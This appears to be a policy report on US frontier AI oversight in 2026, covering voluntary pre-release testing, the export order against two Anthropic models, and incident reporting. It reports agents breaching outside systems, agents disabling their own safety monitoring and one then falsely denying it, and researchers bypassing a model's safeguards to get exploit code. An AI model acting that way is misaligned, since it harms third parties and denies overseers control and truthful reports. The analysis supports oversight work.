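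On 5 May CAISI, the US government's AI testing office, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with the office since 2024, renegotiated their agreements to fit Trump's policy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that experts from other agencies can join the tests through the TRAINS Taskforce.

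But CAISI has no permanent basis in law, so an administration could close it or change its purpose without asking Congress. Its leadership was also unstable that spring. Collin Burns, who had given up Anthropic equity to become director, lost the job after four days, reportedly because White House officials worried about Burns's ties to the company.

Some officials wanted more than voluntary agreements. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one for medicines. An early draft of an executive order would have made review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Technology companies and other White House officials resisted, and by mid-May the draft made review voluntary and gave the government up to 90 days with a model.

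### How 90 days became 30

The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order on 21 May, but called the event off about three hours before it was due to start. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that David Sacks had phoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary system could become a licensing system, slow American developers and give their lead to China. Lennett (2026) writes in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also lobbied against the draft overnight. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead".

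Musk's own company had agreed to CAISI's tests only 16 days earlier, so he was probably not objecting to government testing as such. Frazier and Rozenshtein think opponents disliked the government having any settled role, which they consider shortsighted. Without an agreed procedure, they argue, officials will bargain with companies in private, and after a serious attack a frightened White House will improvise much harsher measures.

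Both industry and Trump's coalition were divided. Some industry officials wanted to keep the review but cut it to 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed. Days before the cancelled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had asked for mandatory tests. On 2 June Trump signed a version that kept most of the draft, allowed 30 days for review instead of 90, and added the commerce secretary to the officials the testing agencies must consult.

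The law firm Jones Walker treats the cut as a sign that the administration saw the window as a tax on competitiveness, because a real safeguard would have been harder to give up. This may be right about the politics, but a shorter window needn't mean weaker tests. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. Suppose that pace continued and the government had 12 testers:

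- With a 90-day window, six models would be under review at any time. Each would have two testers for 90 days, or 180 tester-days.
- With a 30-day window, two models would be under review at any time. Each would have six testers for 30 days, which is also 180 tester-days.

The shorter window would do harm if several companies submitted models in the same week, or if one important test took two months no matter how many people worked on it. Otherwise, the number of qualified testers matters more than the length of the window, and only Congress can appropriate money to hire them.

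### What the order says about testing

The core of Executive Order 14409 is its third section, which the White House wrote so that a developer has to choose to take part:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA develop classified tests of a model's hacking abilities and set a threshold.
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building meets the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, and a model that meets it becomes a "covered frontier model".
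3. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select partners for early access, with the aim of helping to protect critical infrastructure.

The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but gave expert help with a biological weapon could stay below the threshold. Under CAISI's agreements, its staff also look for biological and chemical dangers. The order doesn't mention CAISI and gives NIST, CAISI's parent institute, only a consulting role.

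The 30-day limit also covers only the period before partners get the model. If partners then need six weeks to repair their software, the public could wait two and a half months in all without the government exceeding its limit. The order does not specify who should act if the tests go badly, and a developer that takes part has no duty to delay the release, report accidents or allow an audit.

Clause 3(c) addresses the fear of an "FDA for AI" by stating that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But the clause limits only what officials may do under that section. Another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them, export control, against two Anthropic models. A company therefore can't rely on 3(c) as a promise that the government will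 never block a model.

NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that the order lays the groundwork for a mandatory scheme even though it rules one out. Congress could make the access period compulsory without redesigning the tests. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the order as part of a longer pattern in which the Trump administration governs through broad executive discretion instead of ordinary rules.

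### What the companies and their critics wanted

Frontier developers reacted quietly, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcomed the voluntary approach and the emphasis on fixing weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal rules on the day Trump signed the order. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Fatima Faisal Khan, 2026) examines the blueprint as a proposal for Congress. The company was asking for a national system while accepting informal review. Google agreed to CAISI's tests but declined to comment further on its agreement in May, so its position has to be inferred mainly from what it has signed. Anthropic had supported California's SB 53, which imposes binding duties, and kept working with CAISI while fighting the Pentagon in court over its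 designation as a supply-chain risk.

Three years before the June order, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, recommended mandatory third-party audits and certification in *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023). The order provides neither. Senator Bernie Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans".

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute objected for the opposite reason. He called voluntarism a fiction and said the scheme could give officials influence over much more than security, including content. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that the government could use its say over trusted partners against companies it was in a dispute with. Sanders and Thierer can both be right, because a scheme can be too weak to stop a careless company and still give officials a way to hurt one they dislike.

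### How the scheme has worked since June

On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners instead of the public, at the government's request. The company said that such an access process should not become the "long-term default", according to the risk consultancy RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. The 12-day wait was well within the 30 days in the order and far too short to change the American lead much. It is harder to say what the wait achieved, because OpenAI attributed the limited release to the government's request in its announcement but did not describe a danger.

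*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, says the episode showed that a supposedly voluntary programme had become compulsory, and calls it a de facto licensing regime. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached the same conclusion from the left in August. OpenAI had seen the Commerce Department force Anthropic's models off the market two weeks earlier, so it had reason to think that refusing would hurt its business, though its decision doesn't prove that it acted out of fear. A developer can't tell which requests it can safely refuse, and that uncertainty gives officials some of the power of a licensing office without the deadlines and appeals that a law could provide.

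The administration finished the detailed framework in early August, by its deadline, but would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes smaller laboratories' complaints that they could not learn the rules. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and whether participating companies could share models with foreign governments.

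There is good reason to keep the tests themselves secret. If the questions were public, developers could train a model to do badly on them, and a hostile state could learn which attacks worry the NSA. That reasoning doesn't apply to deadlines, the criteria for choosing partners or the process for challenging a decision. The Center for American Progress warns, for example, that officials could secretly give one party's national committee, but not the other's, early access to a powerful model before an election.

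In late September six companies signed the White House accord, promising internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and oversight by independent board members. Microsoft did not sign, although it has a testing agreement with CAISI. The signatories include Meta, which was not among the five companies with testing agreements in May. Crowell & Moring notes that the signatories allowed only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the promises into law. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies set dates at a meeting with officials on 3 December. They are to hire the auditors by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January 2027. Illinois won't require an audit until 2028, so companies that keep to these dates will have hired auditors about a year before any state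 law requires them to. The 2026 date is for hiring the auditors, not for completing an audit, and the accord doesn't oblige the companies to publish what the auditors find.

### Which duties would have prevented the 2026 accidents

Pre-release testing by the government would probably not have stopped the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, the best-known accident of the year. Officials might have confirmed that the models were good at hacking, but the June order doesn't cover how a company contains a model during its own tests. A report would have come too late, but auditing OpenAI's test environment beforehand would have had a better chance of preventing the attack than government testing, if the auditor had known what to look for.

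A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. The government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Reporting matters most here, although its value depends on when OpenAI learned of the breach. If the company knew in June, a 72-hour deadline like the one in the FRONTIER Act would have produced a report that month. But the report would have gone to the US Commerce Department, so Australia would still have depended on American officials to pass it on. A duty to notify the victim directly would have worked better. If OpenAI discovered the breach only in September, no reporting deadline could have helped, and the company would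 have needed better monitoring, which an auditor can check. Testing would have added little in either case. A test of hacking ability shows whether an agent could enter a health portal, but not whether it will try to when given an unrelated task.

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later the company described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

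The number 19 is hard to interpret because OpenAI's agents may misbehave more than other companies' agents, or OpenAI may look harder for misbehavior and publish more of what it finds. Under a voluntary system, readers can't tell which is true, and the most open company looks the most dangerous. Requiring all companies to report would fix this only if the requirement covered such cases. The three state frontier laws mostly don't cover them, because they define a critical incident narrowly.

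Federal agencies have since written a broader definition. On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. They define a control incident as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. Actions that a hacker tricks the agent into taking don't count, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The agencies also ask for reports of near misses, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. OpenAI's two monitoring cases would probably meet this definition even though nobody was hurt. The federal government has thus described the incidents it wants to know about better than any state law does, but it can't require companies to report them.

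Audits are best suited to the monitoring cases, because an agent's ability to weaken its own supervision is a weakness in the company's controls. In October the evaluation group METR reported that outside testers had found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring. No law required OpenAI to let them in, so this was a success for voluntary oversight, but a company that expects an embarrassing result can choose not to invite testers.

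Testing before release, the duty that the June order comes closest to creating, would have helped least across all these cases. It suits dangers like Mythos, where the worry was what hackers would do with a released model. But the year's accidents happened inside companies or during agents' ordinary work, where audits and reporting can help more. In a statement on the website of the Institute for Law & AI, the institute's Mackenzie Arnold concluded that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient" and asked for mandatory incident reporting and a power to investigate serious cases.

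### What the FTC can do with existing law

The FTC can already compel some answers. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, reportedly asking for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, distrusts the companies' calls for new rules and promises to strictly enforce existing ones (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026).

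These inquiries could give the voluntary promises some force, because the FTC can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. A company that signed the accord and never hired an auditor might have to answer for it. But a company can protect itself by promising little, and the accord is only a page long. To call a practice unfair, the FTC must also show a substantial injury to consumers, a standard that doesn't easily cover an agent that breaks into another company's servers. The FTC also investigates mainly after the event, so it might use a subpoena in October to establish what OpenAI or Anthropic knew in June, too late to warn anyone at the time.

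### Speed and candour

Supporters of voluntary review argue that it adapts faster than law. The NSA can change a classified threshold as soon as models improve, while California legislators would have to amend a statute to replace the limit of 10^26 computing operations. The agencies published their incident practices three months after the Hugging Face attack, but the FRONTIER Act, which dates from the same month as the attack, had not become law by December.

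But an executive order can also be weakened or revoked quickly. A few telephone calls held up the May order for 12 days and cut its review period by two-thirds, and a later president could revoke it in an afternoon. Congress could make participation compulsory and still keep most of the flexibility by leaving the technical thresholds to an agency.

A stronger argument for voluntary review is that it encourages candour. Developers have given CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, which they might resist doing for an agency that could fine them. Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on cooperation, and the blogger thezvi points out in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that companies cooperate because they find its tests useful. Engineers who expect help are likely to volunteer doubts that lawyers would remove from a compulsory filing.

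That openness depends on companies believing they can speak freely, and the events of 2026 gave them reasons for doubt. A company has a motive to share less if a frank answer may lead officials to hold back a model or may end up in an FTC file. That motive remains even in a voluntary scheme, because officials can punish a company without binding rules.

Voluntary schemes also miss the companies that most need checking, although the loss is smaller than critics sometimes suggest. Imagine five careful developers, each with a 5% chance of a serious accident in a year, and a sixth, careless one with a 15% chance. Suppose that a programme of tests and audits cuts any developer's risk by two-fifths, and that the accidents are independent:

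| Who takes part | Chance of at least one serious accident in a year |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 34% |
| The five careful developers | 27% |
| All six | 22% |

On these invented figures, the voluntary programme achieves more than half of the possible reduction. Making it binding adds another five percentage points, all from the one company that would otherwise have stayed out. If that company's accidents were also the most destructive, including it would prevent more harm than the whole voluntary programme.

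American aviation uses both mandatory and voluntary reporting. Airlines must report accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, whose investigators can demand evidence. Pilots can also report their own mistakes in confidence to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator waives some penalties for unintentional violations if they report promptly. Congress could do the same for AI incidents by setting a binding deadline for reporting any case in which an agent enters somebody else's system, and by legally protecting companies that volunteer their near misses. Under such a law, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach once it knew of it, and could have described many of its smaller cases without giving the FTC evidence against itself.

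## The June 2026 export order against two Anthropic models

The absence of safety laws does not necessarily lighten the burden on companies, though opponents of such laws usually assume it does. In June 2026 no federal law governed the release of frontier models, and President Trump had just signed an order that kept government review voluntary. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export control law against Anthropic's two newest models, and the public lost access to one of them for 18 days.

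### From a reported weakness to a shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had extra safeguards against misuse, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through the programme, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

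Within three days, researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. The model pointed out several software flaws and wrote code to demonstrate how an attacker could use one of them. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

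At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for every customer.

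The two sides gave different accounts of what happened before the letter. David Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable, and the company had refused. Anthropic said nobody had shown it a bypass that led to a harmful result. They later settled the dispute through private letters, so the public never learned which account was right, as the Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) points out.

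Anthropic's technical staff began talks at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again, and included their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on procedures for these and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the licence requirement if the company broke these promises or "should circumstances change", as techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported.

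Anthropic also trained a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the settlement placed some of the burden on Fable's users.

### The request to OpenAI

While Anthropic was negotiating, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. It had been showing the models to the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed them with Lutnick on 24 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that officials would approve each customer and limit the launch to around 20 partners, Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported. The limits lasted 12 days.

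Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's position. Companies that lost access to Fable could at least ask a court to strike down the order, but the informality of OpenAI's arrangement left customers waiting for GPT-5.6 with no order to challenge.

### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department can tell a single company by private letter that it needs a licence, without first making a public rule. The department had often used these "is informed" letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never to control access to an AI model. The June letter cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries.

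Both powers require an export. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule fits model weights fairly well, since a Canadian engineer who can copy the weights at Anthropic's San Francisco office has the technology. But a lawyer in Toronto who asks Fable a question receives only an answer, and the weights stay on the server.

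The department's past statements suggest that the lawyer's question is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which the department said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of software as outside export control. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the department's authority to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that authority.

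The government's best reply is that foreign companies can use their access to distil a model, which gives away some of the technology. Harvard Law Review answers by comparing this to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules don't treat sharing the finished program with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

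In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), law professor Alan Rozenshtein offers the government another argument, that some of a model's answers, such as working attack code, might themselves be controlled technology. This could justify restricting dangerous answers, but Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole, so even a Canadian lawyer using them to draft a contract needed a licence. The letter's worldwide scope is also hard to reconcile with a power that concerns military intelligence in particular countries. The department had a respectable argument for protecting the weights but a much weaker one for banning all foreign use.

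On 18 June four members of Congress from both parties, including Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, sent Lutnick 12 questions about the order. They asked whether his department had followed the public notice process that the statute requires for new controls and whether other companies' models had the same capability, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

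Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for attorneys, sued the US government on 23 June. It relied on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers who worked from Canada. The company claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It dropped the case after the controls ended, as Sawicki (2026) reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. No judge ruled on whether using a model is an export, so the department can make the same claim against another developer.

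### Danger, overreaction or retaliation

Sacks described the weakness as grave and said it made a cyber weapon usable. He presented the order as a last resort against a company that had put its product ahead of safety. Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, conceded in *The Anthropic episode* that the order might reflect a legitimate security concern. Anthropic's own statements partly support this view. The company had worked with the American and British governments and others to test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours, and Amazon still found a gap within days. Anthropic also expects someone to eventually find a universal bypass that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. An official who heard about the gap Amazon found could reasonably have feared a bigger one.

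More than 120 security and technology professionals asked the government to lift the order, in an open letter that PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* dates to 14 June. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who organised the letter, said in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026) that Mythos was probably the best model for finding software flaws. But he saw no evidence that Amazon had got Fable to do anything that GPT-5.5, older Claude models and Chinese models couldn't do. He added that GPT-5.5 had no comparable classifier to get around.

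Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that all of them could produce the same demonstration as Fable. It also said that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but outsiders can easily repeat the comparison with other models. If the comparison is right, foreign spies lost almost nothing when Fable went offline.

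Defenders lost more from the order. Glasswing members could not use Mythos 5 to look for weaknesses in their own systems, and Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to both models while it was testing them. The order also shut Anthropic's foreign researchers out of the models for two weeks. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models, including Mythos 5, had broken into the systems of three real organisations in incidents dating back to April, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar. A licence requirement for foreign users does little to address this danger, because the models broke in by themselves. The government may therefore have been right to consider Mythos 5 dangerous but chosen the wrong remedy.

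Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon led to suspicion that the export order was retaliation. The company had refused to let the armed forces use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*. In March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. In June Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that he had been right.

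Two courts have since disagreed about the Pentagon's motives. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the department had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it and wanted to make "a public example" of the company, according to Huamani's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute, which defines supply-chain risk more broadly. The court found, by two votes to one, that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. Anthropic has challenged that decision, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

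Neither ruling concerns the Commerce Department, which issued the export order. The retaliation theory also does not easily explain why officials restricted OpenAI two weeks later, although it was on good terms with the Pentagon, or why the warning came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models. The feud may still have made officials less willing to accept Anthropic's assurances. A written finding with the evidence attached would have let outsiders judge the order without guessing at motives.

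### Rasser's proposal for a review agency

Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, blames the lack of a trusted procedure, whether or not the government was right about Fable. He wants Congress to build an independent agency around CAISI. Every frontier model would go through a 30-day review before release, and a credible, acute threat would trigger a 72-hour emergency review. The agency could then issue a temporary order, but it would have to publish or file a written determination within 30 days. The government would have the burden of proof, orders would lapse if it missed a deadline, and companies could go to court.

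The remedy would depend on the problem:

- For a narrow bypass, the developer would fix it and monitor the model's use.
- If the model gave moderate help to people who misuse it, the agency could narrow access, require more logging or attach conditions to the release.
- If people could bypass the safeguards on a high-risk capability, the agency could restrict the model until the developer had made the required fixes.
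- An acute threat to national security would lead to an emergency order and a classified review.

By Anthropic's account, Fable belonged in the first group, and the company could have trained its new classifier while the model stayed online. By Sacks's account, it belonged in the third or fourth. An agency that started work on 12 June would have had to choose by 15 June. If it had agreed with Sacks, a temporary order could have lasted up to 30 days before the written determination, longer than the actual shutdown. Rasser's procedure would have guaranteed Anthropic a statement of reasons and a hearing, but it would not have guaranteed that Fable came back online sooner.

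Critics expect the companies to capture such an agency, or politicians to misuse it. Rasser replies that the June order already looked like capture, because Amazon's private report to a cabinet secretary led to a worldwide shutdown without independent checks. He would give the agency's leaders fixed, staggered terms, fund it from the federal budget instead of industry fees, limit staff moves between the agency and the companies, and require it to publish unclassified findings. Congress would have to renew the agency periodically.

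Rasser goes too far when he calls the risk of capture "strictly less" than under the present system. A permanent agency would decide on every frontier release, so each company would have a constant reason to court its staff, and a captured agency could favour the same company for years. Fixed terms offer limited protection, since Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members in March 2025 despite their fixed terms. Written procedures can fail too. The appeals court that upheld the Pentagon's designation found that the department had skipped steps the law requires before such a decision, but treated this as harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

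Rasser's safeguards would still make abuse easier to detect, because a biased agency would leave written findings that courts, Congress and rival testers could check, whereas the June order left almost none. The agency would also need far more money than CAISI has. Rasser says CAISI has about 30 staff and cites an estimate that a properly equipped version would cost $84 million a year.

### Eighteen days compared with thirty

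Rasser considers a scheduled 30-day review less burdensome than an 18-day shutdown. The table compares the export order with the limits on GPT-5.6 and with the voluntary review in Trump's June order.

| | Export order on Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 limits | Voluntary review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 18 days | 12 days | Up to 30 days |
| Timing | Three days after release | At release | Before release |
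| Who is affected | Every customer | Everyone except about 20 partners | People waiting for a new model |
| Warning | None | A few days at most | Known in advance |
| Way to object | Lawsuit or negotiation | Negotiation | The developer can decline |

A review before release doesn't take away a tool that people already depend on. Companies can also plan for a review, and Rasser expects much of it to overlap with the tests developers already run. A sudden shutdown interrupts customers' work and may send them to a rival, perhaps a Chinese one.

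But a mandatory review would apply to every frontier model, while shutdowns have so far been rare. Suppose the review adds ten days to each release, after allowing for overlap, and that without it the government shuts down one new model in ten for 18 days. Shutdowns would then average 1.8 days per release. If a day of interruption does five times as much damage as a day of waiting, that is equivalent to nine days of waiting, about the same burden as the review. Rasser's claim therefore holds only if shutdowns are fairly common, unusually damaging, or much less likely once a review exists.

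That last condition is uncertain. Fable had already gone through government testing when Amazon found the gap, so more testing might have missed it too. A standing review would have helped mainly after the discovery, by giving officials a record of what Fable and other models could do. Rasser also says the June episode shows that the voluntary approach failed by its own standards. That criticism is unfair to Trump's order, since agencies didn't finish the framework until August.

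The June 2026 export order shows that a company can face a regulatory burden even without standing rules. Anthropic lost its best product overnight, and other developers had to consider whether they could identify their users' nationality, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. But one case can't show how often such orders will come, and Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon makes its case a poor guide to how officials would treat other companies.

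A safety law would not necessarily have prevented the order. California's SB 53 had been in force for more than five months when Lutnick's letter arrived, but it gave Anthropic no protection against a federal export control. A federal safety law would protect against such an order only if it also limited the government's existing powers, as the FRONTIER Act would for imminent catastrophic risks.

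## European AI rules and American trade pressure

OpenAI and Anthropic also sell their models in the European Union, which has had binding rules for them since August 2025. President Trump has promised to protect American technology companies from European regulation, with tariffs if necessary. Most of the dispute concerns competition and online content, so whether this pressure would also weaken AI safety oversight depends on which rules the EU gave up.

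### Three European laws

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a competition law for "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms other businesses need in order to reach customers. A company normally qualifies if it has €7.5 billion in yearly EU revenue or a market value of €75 billion, and its platform has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. A gatekeeper may not, for example, rank its own services above those of its rivals.

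The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal material, and to explain how they moderate posts.

The AI Act regulates AI according to risk. It bans a few uses and sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It sets separate requirements for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

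| | DMA | DSA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Competition | Online content | AI systems and models |
| Heaviest duties | Gatekeepers | Platforms and search engines with 45 million EU users | Makers of high-risk systems and of the most powerful general-purpose models |
| Maximum fine, as a share of worldwide yearly revenue | 10%, or 20% for repeat offences | 6% | 3% for general-purpose models, 7% for banned uses |
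| Tests for dangerous capabilities | None | None | Required for the most powerful models |

Stopping Google from favouring its own shopping results does not make OpenAI's agents less likely to escape from a test. The DSA is more relevant to AI. In January 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, used it to open a case against X over sexualised images of real people that the platform's chatbot, Grok, had produced. But that case concerns illegal content, and only the AI Act requires developers to look for catastrophic risks.

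### From a memorandum to a promised investigation

In a memorandum of 21 February 2025, *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump ordered officials to identify foreign practices that harm American digital companies and to suggest countermeasures. According to the law firm Thompson Coburn, he also ordered them to investigate whether EU or British policies encourage companies to undermine free speech.

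His main weapon is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. Under it, the US Trade Representative (USTR) can investigate a foreign practice, and the government can respond with tariffs or other penalties if it finds the practice unjustifiable, unreasonable or discriminatory. The administration has threatened to use this power against European digital rules several times:

- In September 2025 the Commission fined Google about $3.5 billion in an antitrust case. Trump responded by threatening a Section 301 investigation, as Fortnam (2025), in *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*, reported.
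- In December 2025 the USTR threatened fees or restrictions on European companies. Bloomberg's *US Threatens to Strike Back Against EU Firms for Digital Tax* names Accenture, Siemens and Spotify among the possible targets. The French AI developer Mistral was another.
- In April 2026 the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, told a House committee that he hoped for "outcomes" on digital rules from the EU, South Korea and Australia, according to The Korea Times (2026). He also confirmed talks with the Commission about the DMA, "really for the first time ever", as quoted in ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026).
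- On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million, about $1 billion, for using its search engine and app store to steer people to its own services. A day later Trump announced a formal investigation, predicted a "substantial" tariff and said the penalties would be "entirely reversed", according to Superville and Binkley (2026), in *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*.

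As of early December, more than four months later, the digital investigation does not seem to have formally begun. The USTR opens a case by publishing a notice that defines the practices under investigation, and a social media post is not a substitute. SBS's *트럼프 행정부, 한국·EU·호주 디지털 규제 무역법 301조 조사 검토*, citing Politico, reported in late November that the USTR was still preparing cases against the EU, South Korea and Australia. Townhall's opinion article *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026) was still urging Trump on 28 November to start the investigation.

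Two other Section 301 cases make the position confusing, although neither concerns technology rules. In July the administration used the same law to put tariffs on more than 60 countries over forced labour. In late November the USTR proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods because of excess factory capacity, according to Wiley Rein's *USTR Announces Affirmative Section 301 Determinations And Proposes New Tariffs* (2026). The USTR opened the capacity case on 11 March and took about eight and a half months to propose tariffs. At that pace, a digital case opened in January 2027 would lead to proposed tariffs around September or October, though the threat could influence Brussels long before then.

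### Whether the AI Act is a target

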